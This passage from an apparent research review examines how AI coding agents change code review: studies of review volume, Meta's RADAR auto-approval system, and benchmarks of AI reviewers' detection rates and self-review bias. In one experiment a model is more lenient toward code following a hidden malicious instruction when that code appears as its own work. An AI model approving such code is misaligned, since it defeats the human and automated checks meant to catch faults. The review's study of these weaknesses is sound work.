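If weaker review had let more faulty code through, developers should have had to undo or repair more of it. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly across the company, and it did not rise among individual developers' pull requests after they adopted AI. The number of reverts did go up, but the share can still fall when the total number of pull requests grows faster, as the earlier arithmetic on reverts showed.

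The researchers found that within seven days of merging an AI-authored pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. Faulty code could explain the first increase but not the second. After adjusting for how busy the authors were, the researchers found no significant difference between the two increases over either seven or fourteen days.

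This check is rough because it counts any later fix by the same author in the same repository, even one to unrelated code, and misses fixes by colleagues.

At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer was 2.6 times what it would otherwise have been, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. Developers may have used agents to clear a backlog of old faults, or they may have been repairing new ones. Without the company's list of reported faults, He and colleagues could not tell which. Part of the increase may also come from sorting pull requests by title, because AI tools write more regular titles than people do.

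He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they do not rule out slower damage. Supporters of replacement can fairly point out that the company merged far more code without human comment and that no wave of reverts followed. But a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change. The records contain no data on outages or on how hard the code had become to change. They also end in April 2026, soon after review reached its lowest level, so slow-acting faults had little time to appear.

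### Hundreds of firms with longer queues

Chen and Stratton compared Jellyfish's client firms before and after they adopted AI tools. They argue that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths, because buying the tools involves security checks, legal approval and small trials, and how long these take has little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

The August 2026 version of their paper covered 718 firms. The November version has more recent data and covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. All figures below are from the November version, as reported in a blog post about it, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). Each row of the table is a separate estimate, so the rows need not add up.

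| Measure | Change after a firm adopted coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

A resolved issue is a task the firm has finished and released, so it is closer to useful output than a line of code is. Firms wrote much more code but resolved only slightly more issues. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, and reviewers spent longer on them and left more comments. According to the abstract of the August version, a larger share of changes also needed revision.

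Woodruff had written days earlier that most teams respond to a large increase in AI-written code by approving it without careful review. He withdrew the claim after reading the paper, because the typical firm in it had responded by "reading harder".

Firms also seem to have moved people towards review. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. Since pull requests rose by 35.7%, review labour per pull request rose by about 6% (1.434 ÷ 1.357). At He and colleagues' company, by contrast, pull requests had grown twice as fast as the number of reviewers.

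The result on bug reports is mildly reassuring. Firms released somewhat more work, but bug reports per developer did not rise significantly, and the estimate showed a slight fall. Woodruff notes, however, that a count of bug reports is very different from a count of outages, on which the paper has no data. Agents could also lower the count directly, since a developer who can have a fault fixed in minutes may not file a report.

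He also suspects that companies that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. If so, the study is more relevant to well-run teams than a random sample of firms would be, but its averages could still hide firms where reviewers had stopped reading the code.

### Code written against software released

Woodruff thinks the gap between extra pull requests and extra finished work comes from reviewers "catching things and sending them back." If so, review still works under a heavy load. But some of the extra code may not become finished software because it is worthless or because the team hasn't decided what it wants.

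In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the gap in more detail, using the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and Microsoft's records of their AI use. Many developers who appear not to use AI use it privately and so make a poor comparison group. The researchers instead matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools that do not use AI.

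Interactive agents increased lines of code by an estimated 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Autocomplete had smaller effects, which also shrank between writing code and releasing it, with 228% more lines and 10% more releases. Developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made about 30% more releases than they would have without any of these tools.

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate how easily code can substitute for that effort, on a scale where zero means that it can't substitute at all. The answer is 0.25, which is low. A simplified version with a single stage shows what this implies. If code and human effort both start at 1 and count equally, then

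output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent of −3 follows from the estimate, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and any amount beyond that adds less than one percentage point. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights give a ceiling. A team can get past it only by increasing human effort or making that effort more productive.

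The study supports the idea that there is a human bottleneck somewhere between writing code and releasing it. It does not show that the bottleneck is review, because deciding what to build, testing the product and preparing a release also take human effort. Some of the gap between the growth in pull requests and the growth in releases may come from bigger releases. If pull requests rise by 65% and releases by 20%, the average release contains about 38% more pull requests (1.65 ÷ 1.20), which is itself a loss of discipline for a team that relies on small batches.

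Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The supply of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The researchers can't tell whether this is because the apps are low quality or because users take time to discover them. Their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, which is what many professional teams work on.

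### Other reasons approval might have slowed

Chen and Stratton measured review directly, but the longer approval times they found don't prove that reviewers were overwhelmed. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article on the August version, suggests that stricter approval rules after outages could explain part of the slowdown. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed said that, after AI-generated commits caused outages, the engineer's company required a senior colleague to approve any AI-generated code.

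A rule like this would lengthen the wait for a reviewer, because a firm has few senior engineers. Another interviewee worked on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes, and that engineer looked at the interviewee's work about once a week. Such a rule would less obviously make a review take longer once it had begun, although senior reviewers may be more demanding. In the estimates, waiting and active review grew by almost the same percentage, so a shortage of permitted approvers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Many firms would also have had to introduce similar rules to move an average over 655 firms, and a single interview is weak evidence that they did.

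Even if stricter rules caused the delay, AI would still be the underlying cause wherever a firm tightened its rules because agents had broken something. But the lesson for other teams would change, because the delay would come from deliberate caution, which a firm could limit to risky changes, rather than from a review queue that the team couldn't keep up with.

The average pull request grew far too little to account for the 58.5% increase in active review time, unless the added lines were unusually hard to understand. Lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, so average size rose by about 6% (1.44 ÷ 1.357).

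Higher volume alone doesn't explain the extra comments well either. More pull requests would make each one wait longer, but hurried reviewers would, if anything, write fewer comments on each. The extra comments suggest that the changes arrived in a worse state or that reviewers had become more suspicious of them. Chen and Stratton favour the first of these explanations and build it into their model, in which AI raises the amount of code and also affects its quality. Pipeline Mag concludes that hiring more reviewers may address the wrong cause if the problem is poor drafts.

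Automated reviewers could also have written some of the additional comments. By November, 79.1% of the firms had adopted such tools, though Woodruff reports that people still did most of the reviewing and commenting.

### Why one study found thinner review and the other slower review

The firms faced different amounts of extra work. Pull requests rose by about a third in Chen and Stratton's estimate and more than tripled at He and colleagues' company. The first figure is an estimate of what agents added, while the second is total growth, including growth from a larger workforce. The two are therefore not strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to matter.

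Human reviewers commented more in both studies. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviews with comments rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. At the average firm in Chen and Stratton's study, pull requests rose 35.7% and comments on each rose 38.6%, so the total number of comments rose to about 1.9 times its earlier level (1.357 × 1.386). An increase of that size more than kept pace with the extra pull requests at the average firm, but it fell far short at the company where pull requests tripled.

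The company also had a target that rewarded merging. A reviewer who spent an afternoon on one difficult change did nothing to help meet that target, and might even have delayed a merge. He and colleagues looked for signs that developers had gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found none. But the company had no similar target for how many changes people reviewed or how closely, so reviews could become fewer or less thorough without affecting its measure of success. The researchers recommend that companies set goals for the coverage and depth of review alongside any goal for output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

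The studies also measure review differently. He and colleagues counted the share of pull requests with any human comment, while Chen and Stratton averaged the number of comments per change. These measures can move in opposite directions, so the same firm could look more rigorous in one study and less rigorous in the other. Suppose reviewers comment on four of every ten changes and write five comments on each of those, an average of two per change. Later they comment on only two of every ten but write 14 comments on each. The average has risen by 40%, to 2.8, while the share of changes with a comment has halved.

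The studies mostly agree on the measures they share. AI-authored pull requests at He and colleagues' company also drew more comments and spent longer in review than comparable ones. He and colleagues' study also counts the changes that received no discussion. Average approval times and comment counts rose at the other firms, but those averages can't show whether changes went undiscussed there too.

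Slower review may also precede thinner review. At He and colleagues' company, waiting times grew through 2025 and fell only as more changes bypassed human review. Firms that now have long queues could follow, and they might want to because faster review could raise output. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff fears that executives will read these numbers as a reason to remove review. Approval times would fall whether a firm made review faster with smaller changes and better tests or had a model approve more changes.

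The studies suggest that well-run teams can keep review from collapsing if they give up some speed. The average firm in Chen and Stratton's sample maintained or increased its scrutiny, but accepted longer waits and lost most of the extra speed. Ronacher recommends a similar tradeoff. Neither study sorted firms by how strict their reviews were before AI, so neither can show whether strict firms made this tradeoff more often than lax ones.

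### Review of AI-written code in open source

Open-source projects face the same increase in code, but most have no employer to assign reviewers or set targets. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had been reviewed only by other agents. A person had visibly taken part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

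Duma and colleagues counted any pull request without comments as unreviewed, so the 61% does not measure neglect. Their method would also count silent approvals as unreviewed, and these made up half of all pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied. A fairer comparison is between the 16% of pull requests with visible human participation and the 21% that people commented on at that company by the end.

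The figure also depends heavily on which repositories are included. When Duma and colleagues compared only repositories that contained both agents' and people's pull requests, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of people's. A person took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. In the remaining repositories, about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. The high overall figure therefore comes mostly from projects where visible review of agents' work is rare, and it is not evidence that maintainers treat agents' work more leniently than people's.

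The form of human participation differed. Among reviewed pull requests, people did all the reviewing for 25% of those written by people but only 8% of those written by agents. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing style check, compared with fewer than 2% on people's pull requests. A person may give such an instruction after reading the code closely or without reading it at all. If developers in firms also steer agents through comments, some of the increase that Chen and Stratton found may be instructions to agents rather than criticism of their code. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, which could explain some of the differences between people's and agents' pull requests.

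*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers projects with a stronger habit of review. The researchers analysed merged pull requests from 224 organisations that publish AI research code, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters from late 2025 to mid-2026. The review rate for pull requests without detectable AI use stayed at about 80%. The rate for those with detectable AI use was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor instead of by pull request.

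AI users' pull requests can have a lower review rate overall even when the average AI user's rate matches that of people who don't use AI. Suppose three people use AI. One merges 100 pull requests, and colleagues review 70 of them. The other two merge ten each, and colleagues review nine of each person's ten. Colleagues have then reviewed 88 of the 120 pull requests, or 73%, but the average of the three people's rates (70%, 90% and 90%) is 83%. If people who don't use AI have a rate of 83% on both measures, the gap is ten points by pull request and zero by contributor.

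Weighting by contributor shows that the typical person's AI-assisted work gets as much review as anyone else's, so using AI does not in itself seem to make colleagues review a developer's work less. The rate by pull request matters more to anyone who relies on the software, since an unreviewed change is just as risky when it comes from somebody who submits hundreds. That rate is lower, apparently because heavy contributors produce more than their colleagues have time to review.

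As an extreme case, the researchers set apart 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, a volume that implies automation. Colleagues reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and fewer than 30% at the lowest point of the later period. Among repositories active throughout, the decline was smaller, to a median of 40%.

Even where the review rate held steady, reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 rate on pull requests without detectable AI use, and to 36% on those with it. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying these figures suggests that comments per contributor stayed level or rose by up to about 30% (2.8 × 0.36 ≈ 1.0 and 2.8 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3). This estimate is rough because it combines a median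 with an average over all pull requests. Similarly, He and colleagues found that the median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month as the work doubled. Agents may also use more lines than a person would for the same task, in which case comments per line would fall even if reviewers were as attentive as before.

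## Whether automated review can stand in for human reading

At the company in He and colleagues' study, people commented on a smaller share of changes as automated review spread to most changes. Monperrus would welcome automated review replacing human review for routine changes. Whether this is safe depends on what automated reviewers miss and which changes a team lets them approve. Meta has tried it on hundreds of thousands of carefully chosen changes.

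### How Meta's RADAR approves changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can approve and land (Meta's word for merge) a change without a human reviewer. Meta introduced it because review was falling behind. Over a year, changes per developer had risen by 51%, the changes that people landed had roughly doubled in size, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours had fallen.

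A change goes through the following steps, and one that fails any of them goes to a person:

1. RADAR sorts changes by author and source. People write some of them, and bots produce the rest. Some bots run a fixed program that makes the same kind of edit everywhere. Others use a language model, often with a "runbook", a stored prompt for one kind of job such as deleting unused code.
2. Eligibility rules exclude open-source code and code that falls under financial-reporting law. A runbook needs a clean record over the previous 60 days, with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. It also has a daily limit. A human author needs a suitable role and a team on call to deal with failures.
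3. A machine-learning model scores the change by how likely it is to cause a production incident. Changes from trusted runbooks must be among the safest 50%, and those from other AI tools among the safest 20%. For human-written changes, the usual limit is the safest 5%.
4. A language model reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing dead code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a logic error, a security weakness or a large structural change blocks approval.
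5. Deterministic checks apply fixed rules, with no model's judgement involved. For human-written changes, for example, the automated build and tests must have an acceptable result, and the change must not touch certain files. Some of these checks run before the language model does.
6. The change lands. For a bot's change there is a delay first, during which a person can still reject it. A human author can land an approved change at once and have a colleague review it afterwards, or skip that review if the change meets stricter criteria.

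Edits by a fixed program can skip the risk score and the language model, because Meta has already vetted the program itself.

When Adams and colleagues wrote, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. Their median review time was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. The paper also gives a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to finish a change, which cannot be right as worded because a time cannot fall by more than 100%.

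### Why a low incident rate does not show that RADAR equals a human reviewer

RADAR handles changes that were unlikely to cause trouble in the first place. To explain the risk score, Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a company makes 100,000 changes, of which 100 cause incidents:

| Group | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
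|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| All others | 90,000 | 40 | about 0.04% |

The flagged changes are more than thirteen times as likely to cause an incident, before any review. Even if the company's best engineers reviewed the flagged changes and a reviewer that approved everything handled the rest, the rest could still have the lower incident rate. RADAR's limits are mostly much stricter than the one in this example, and the rule about clean records removes more risk. Selection could therefore account for much of the fiftyfold difference, though the example cannot show how much.

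The rates are also per change reviewed, and RADAR landed only 62% of the changes it reviewed. Some of the others may never have landed, and those could not have caused an incident. If none of them landed, and every change in the comparison group did, RADAR's incident rate per landed change would be about one thirty-first of the comparison group's, and its revert rate a little over half. If the others landed after a person reviewed them, human review partly explains the low rates.

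The paper's closest comparison with human reviewers is in a footnote. Experts examined all the incidents by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have missed every one, although the footnote's wording is ambiguous. They made this judgement after the fact, and the paper does not give the number of incidents.

A fair comparison would start with changes that had already passed all of RADAR's checks. Meta could randomly assign half of them to human review before landing, land the rest without it, and compare the incidents, reverts and later repairs in the two groups. Incidents are so rare that the test would need about 60,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the incident rate had doubled from the example's 0.04%. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta has enough changes for the test, but people would have to review about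 60,000 of them.

An easier test for Meta would be to compare changes just inside the risk limit with those just outside it. The two groups are almost equally risky, but only those outside must go to a person. Meta has moved the limit once, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, but Adams and colleagues report safety only for all reviewed changes together, so the average could hide more frequent incidents among the newly admitted ones. One part of Meta sets the limit for bots so loosely that it relies on the language model instead, and separate results from there would be a better test of automated reading.

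RADAR is good evidence only that a company with extensive testing and gradual releases can let many low-risk changes through without human review and see few failures. Monperrus would go further and let agents approve most features and bug fixes. Judging that proposal requires knowing how many faults an AI reviewer misses in ordinary changes.

### What AI reviewers catch

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 old changes from 98 established open-source projects, each containing a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, while the other half had got past review and been fixed later by developers. The researchers didn't tell the AI reviewer that there was a bug, and counted a success if one of its top five findings described it.

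The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs for about $3 per change. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 47.7%. The improvement took five months, from February to July 2026, so any figure will soon be out of date.

Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that had got past them. A team that replaced its reviewers with this agent would lose about a fifth of the bugs its people now catch, but would catch nearly two thirds of those they now miss. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how good the people are. If a team's reviewers catch a share h of all the bugs that eventually come to light, the agent would catch

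0.796 × h + 0.642 × (1 − h).

The two are equal when h is about 0.76. On these figures, a team would do better with the agent only if its reviewers catch fewer than about 76% of such bugs. The calculation assumes that the agent's rates would be the same for every team, and it ignores bugs that nobody has found.

Yang and colleagues calculate that using both people and the agent would be better still, catching 82.1% of the bugs (the half that people had already caught plus 64.2% of the rest). But this assumes that people would read as carefully with an AI review in front of them as they did without one. The researchers cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

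*When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a team in Google's Office of the CTO that uses AI to guide human reviewers. Each pull request comes with an AI-written summary of what changes, what might break and how risky it is. The summary could help a reviewer find the important lines in a long change, or draw attention away from a fault it omits. Boonstra also describes "approval fatigue", in which developers facing a constant stream of small requests start to click "Approve" by reflex.

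AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse when Yang and colleagues repeated their test on 800 changes from two very large private codebases. In the open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 22.8% in the private codebases. To confirm the others, a reviewer had to know the project, read other files or run the program. This difference in visibility explained about a fifth of the drop in performance. Many professional teams work on code more like the private set, although few have codebases as large.

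In runs by the leading models, the agent opened the file that contained the bug 95.6% of the time, but it reported a problem in that file only 80.2% of the time and identified the actual bug 56.2% of the time. The agents seldom ran the code. They had more trouble with larger changes and changes that mixed several kinds of work, which is one more reason for teams to keep changes small. They were better than people at finding severe bugs and reliability problems, but worse at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

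Other tests found lower detection rates. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that the best of nine systems detected about a third of known defects in 174 changes to open-source Python projects. They used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and gave most of them only the changed lines. *CR-Bench-v2* also uses problems that users reported after the merge, so its result is best compared with the 64.2% for bugs that had got past human review. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), agents found only about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

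### False alarms and comments that developers ignore

Yang and colleagues' test contains only faulty changes and counts only the bugs found, so a tool that flagged everything would face little penalty, even though developers would soon stop reading its comments. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often judge correct code as failing to meet its requirements.

Tool makers therefore have to choose between missing faults and raising false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain how OpenAI made this choice for the reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

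P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves $200 of later work, checking it takes $20 of a developer's time, and a false alarm costs another $30 in lost trust. If the reviewer is 50% sure of a fault, the comment is worth $65 (100 − 20 − 15). At 15%, it is worth about −$16 (30 − 20 − 25.50), and the reviewer should say nothing. But if the fault could cost $50,000, even a 15% suspicion is well worth reporting.

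OpenAI deliberately accepted somewhat fewer detections in return for fewer false alarms. This makes sense for a tool that advises people, but causes a problem if a team lets the same tool approve changes. The tool may not report a possible flaw that a person would have wanted to investigate, so a review without comments is weaker evidence of sound code than it seems. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

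How often developers act on AI comments depends heavily on the tool and on what researchers count as acting. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. Because the agents made more than three times as many suggestions, developers adopted almost the same number from each, roughly 14,600 from agents and 14,500 from people. They left about 73,000 of the agents' suggestions unused.

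An unused suggestion isn't always a false alarm. In a sample of 383 suggestions that developers had responded to but not adopted, 28.7% were wrong, while for 24.0% the developer had made a different fix. Where the developer made a different fix, the AI reviewer may well have found a real problem but proposed a poor solution.

At OpenAI, 52.7% of the reviewer's comments led the author to change the code. The appliance maker Beko reported that developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites Beko's figure but cautions that closing a discussion does not prove that anyone repaired the fault. Zhong and colleagues used a stricter measure, counting only suggestions that included replacement code and ended up in the merged version.

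Anthropic, which leaves approval of pull requests to people, has published favourable results for its own review tool. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the tool was introduced, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. The increase presumably includes the tool's own comments, so it does not show a rise in human review. The true error rate is probably higher than the reported figure, because busy engineers can ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

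Automated review comments that developers find useful may still miss the main fault. Pereira and colleagues rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged the tool by how much developers liked its comments would greatly overestimate how many defects it caught.

### Whether a model shares the blind spots of the code's author

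If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may misunderstand the task in the same way both times, and it may judge its own work too leniently. Reviewing in a fresh session can address the leniency by removing the record of writing the code, but it cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models are lenient toward their own code by having them rate identical code in different settings. Models rated a working change above a faulty one about 99% of the time in a fresh session, but 89% of the time when they gave the rating in the same response in which they wrote the code. In one experiment, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious hidden instruction if the code appeared as its own earlier work. Simply telling the model that it had written the code made little difference.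 A team can avoid most of this effect by starting the review in a new session.

*Style, Not Self* (2026) gives further reason to doubt that models consistently favour their own code. Models that seemed to recognise their own solutions were mostly responding to surface cues, and the one clear case of a model preferring its own work disappeared under additional controls.

Gaps in knowledge that the writing and reviewing models share are harder to remove. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested models on converting programs from Python 2 to Python 3, where some operations give different results. Dividing 3 by 2, for example, gives 1 in Python 2 and 1.5 in Python 3. When the models reviewed their own conversions, they caught about 68% of the cases in which the program's behaviour had changed, but the rate varied sharply between models. The model that made the most such errors caught all of them,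 while another caught none of its own. In some reviews, the model correctly described the difference between the two versions but still concluded that the program would behave as before.

Models can often recognise faults in code they have just written, so self-review has some value. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models identified 70 of 89 proven security weaknesses in their own code when asked to look for them. They missed about a fifth, even though they had been told what kind of problem to look for.

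A different model might catch what the first one misses, but only if it is good enough. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then reviewed and corrected their own and each other's solutions without running the code. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | Codex GPT-5.5 reviews |
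|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex improved its own drafts considerably, though Claude improved them more. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired three programs and broke thirteen that had worked. In this experiment, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it differed from the writer. However, the problems were short, precisely described puzzles, and few tasks at work are specified so clearly.

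In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. One review by the model that wrote the pieces plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the writing model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain could come from using a more capable reviewer. The experiment was small, and Song could not fully verify the records of the writing model's reviews.

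Monperrus's safeguard of requiring several agents to agree depends on the agents making different mistakes. Yang and colleagues tried something similar by pooling three AI reviews of each change. A single review caught 57% of bugs. Pooled reviews caught about 61% when all three came from the same model and about 60% when they came from three different models, so using different models brought no extra benefit. Because people had written much of the code, this result concerns mistakes that reviewers share with one another, not those they share with the code's author.

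OpenAI has a direct interest in the question, because the same model writes and reviews code in Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex-written pull requests and 53% of those on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues regard the reviewer as similarly effective on both. But in a separate test on known faults, the reviewer consistently found more of them in human-written code. That would fit a blind spot shared by the writing and reviewing model, but the faults in Codex's code may have been harder to find.

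Reviewers with no shared training can still make the same error if they rely on the same false account of the change. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, every model approved a faulty condition because it worked as intended according to both a code comment and the pull request description. A coding agent often writes the code, the comment and the description, so a single misunderstanding can appear in all three. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, asks what independent evidence is left when one model writes a change and another approves it, and recommends adding other kinds of checks, such as static analysis and human-written tests, in proportion to the risk. In the online shop, a person could write down before coding starts that two discounts must never bring a price below zero, so that the reviewer can check the code against a requirement that did not come from the agent.

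### How teams use AI review now

Many teams already let AI agents check their own work. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review, so it stands to gain if companies worry about their review capacity or about agents reviewing their own code.

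Teams can rely on an agent's self-review and still use other checks. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it is merged, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Verifying the flags protects a team against false alarms but not against faults the AI reviewer missed. To count those faults, a team has to record the defects that reach production and trace them back to the reviews that missed them. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track such defects, fewer than the 30% whose organisations track how many tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for) their tools use.

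## Whether the people responsible still understand the code

A person needs to know more than the changed lines to judge an AI reviewer's findings or notice what it has missed. Suppose a customer of the online shop has a $100 order with discounts of 10% and $20. The shop takes off the percentage first, so the customer pays $70. A new pull request takes off the $20 first, which makes the price $72. The new code is tidy and its tests pass. But the refund code, in another file, still calculates prices the old way, so a customer who returns the goods gets back $2 too little. A reviewer who has read only the changed lines can check the style and the arithmetic, but only someone who knows the refund code can see that the design is wrong.

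Most of the bugs in the private codebases that Yang and colleagues tested were not visible in the changed lines alone. Firms already depend on reviewers who know the rest of the code, since Chen and Stratton found that people familiar with the code do most reviews. Reviewing also keeps this knowledge current. According to Houck, RADAR's engineers at Meta acknowledge that colleagues may share less of it as automated review expands.

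### Cognitive debt and intent debt

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) describes a student team in her entrepreneurship course that was building software quickly. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places and progress had stalled. The students blamed messy code, but the deeper problem Storey found was that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

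She calls this loss of shared understanding cognitive debt. In a later paper, *Cognitive Tours* (2026), she describes it as a state in which nobody can confidently explain how a system works or predict what a change will do. Intent debt is a lack of clearly stated goals, constraints and reasons to guide development. Technical debt is in the code, cognitive debt is in people's heads, and intent debt is in missing or outdated documents.

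The shop's discount code could have cognitive debt and intent debt without technical debt. Suppose an agent wrote it, and it is short, clear and well tested. A year later, a manager asks whether the shop can apply the fixed discount first. The team has cognitive debt if nobody knows what else depends on the present order. It has intent debt if no document records whether someone chose that order for a reason, such as an agreement with a supplier, or the agent simply picked it. If one colleague remembered the reason but had never written it down, the team would have intent debt but could still answer the manager.

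Storey thinks AI may reduce technical debt while increasing the other two. That would fit DX's finding that maintainability ratings improved while developers' confidence in making changes fell, although other explanations are possible.

### Trials of what developers learn

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial carried out at Anthropic. The 52 developers in the trial used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

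Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned to debug by hitting more errors and having to fix them.

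The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to check their own understanding | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
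| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. This suggests that developers can use AI without learning less, but it doesn't prove that asking questions made the difference, because Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned access to the assistant, not how people used it. More curious or capable developers may have chosen to ask more questions.

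Chat assistants leave more of the work to the developer than coding agents do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer-science students build a browser game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code, even though they could inspect every edit and read a summary of it. Agent users who pasted in prompts and accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

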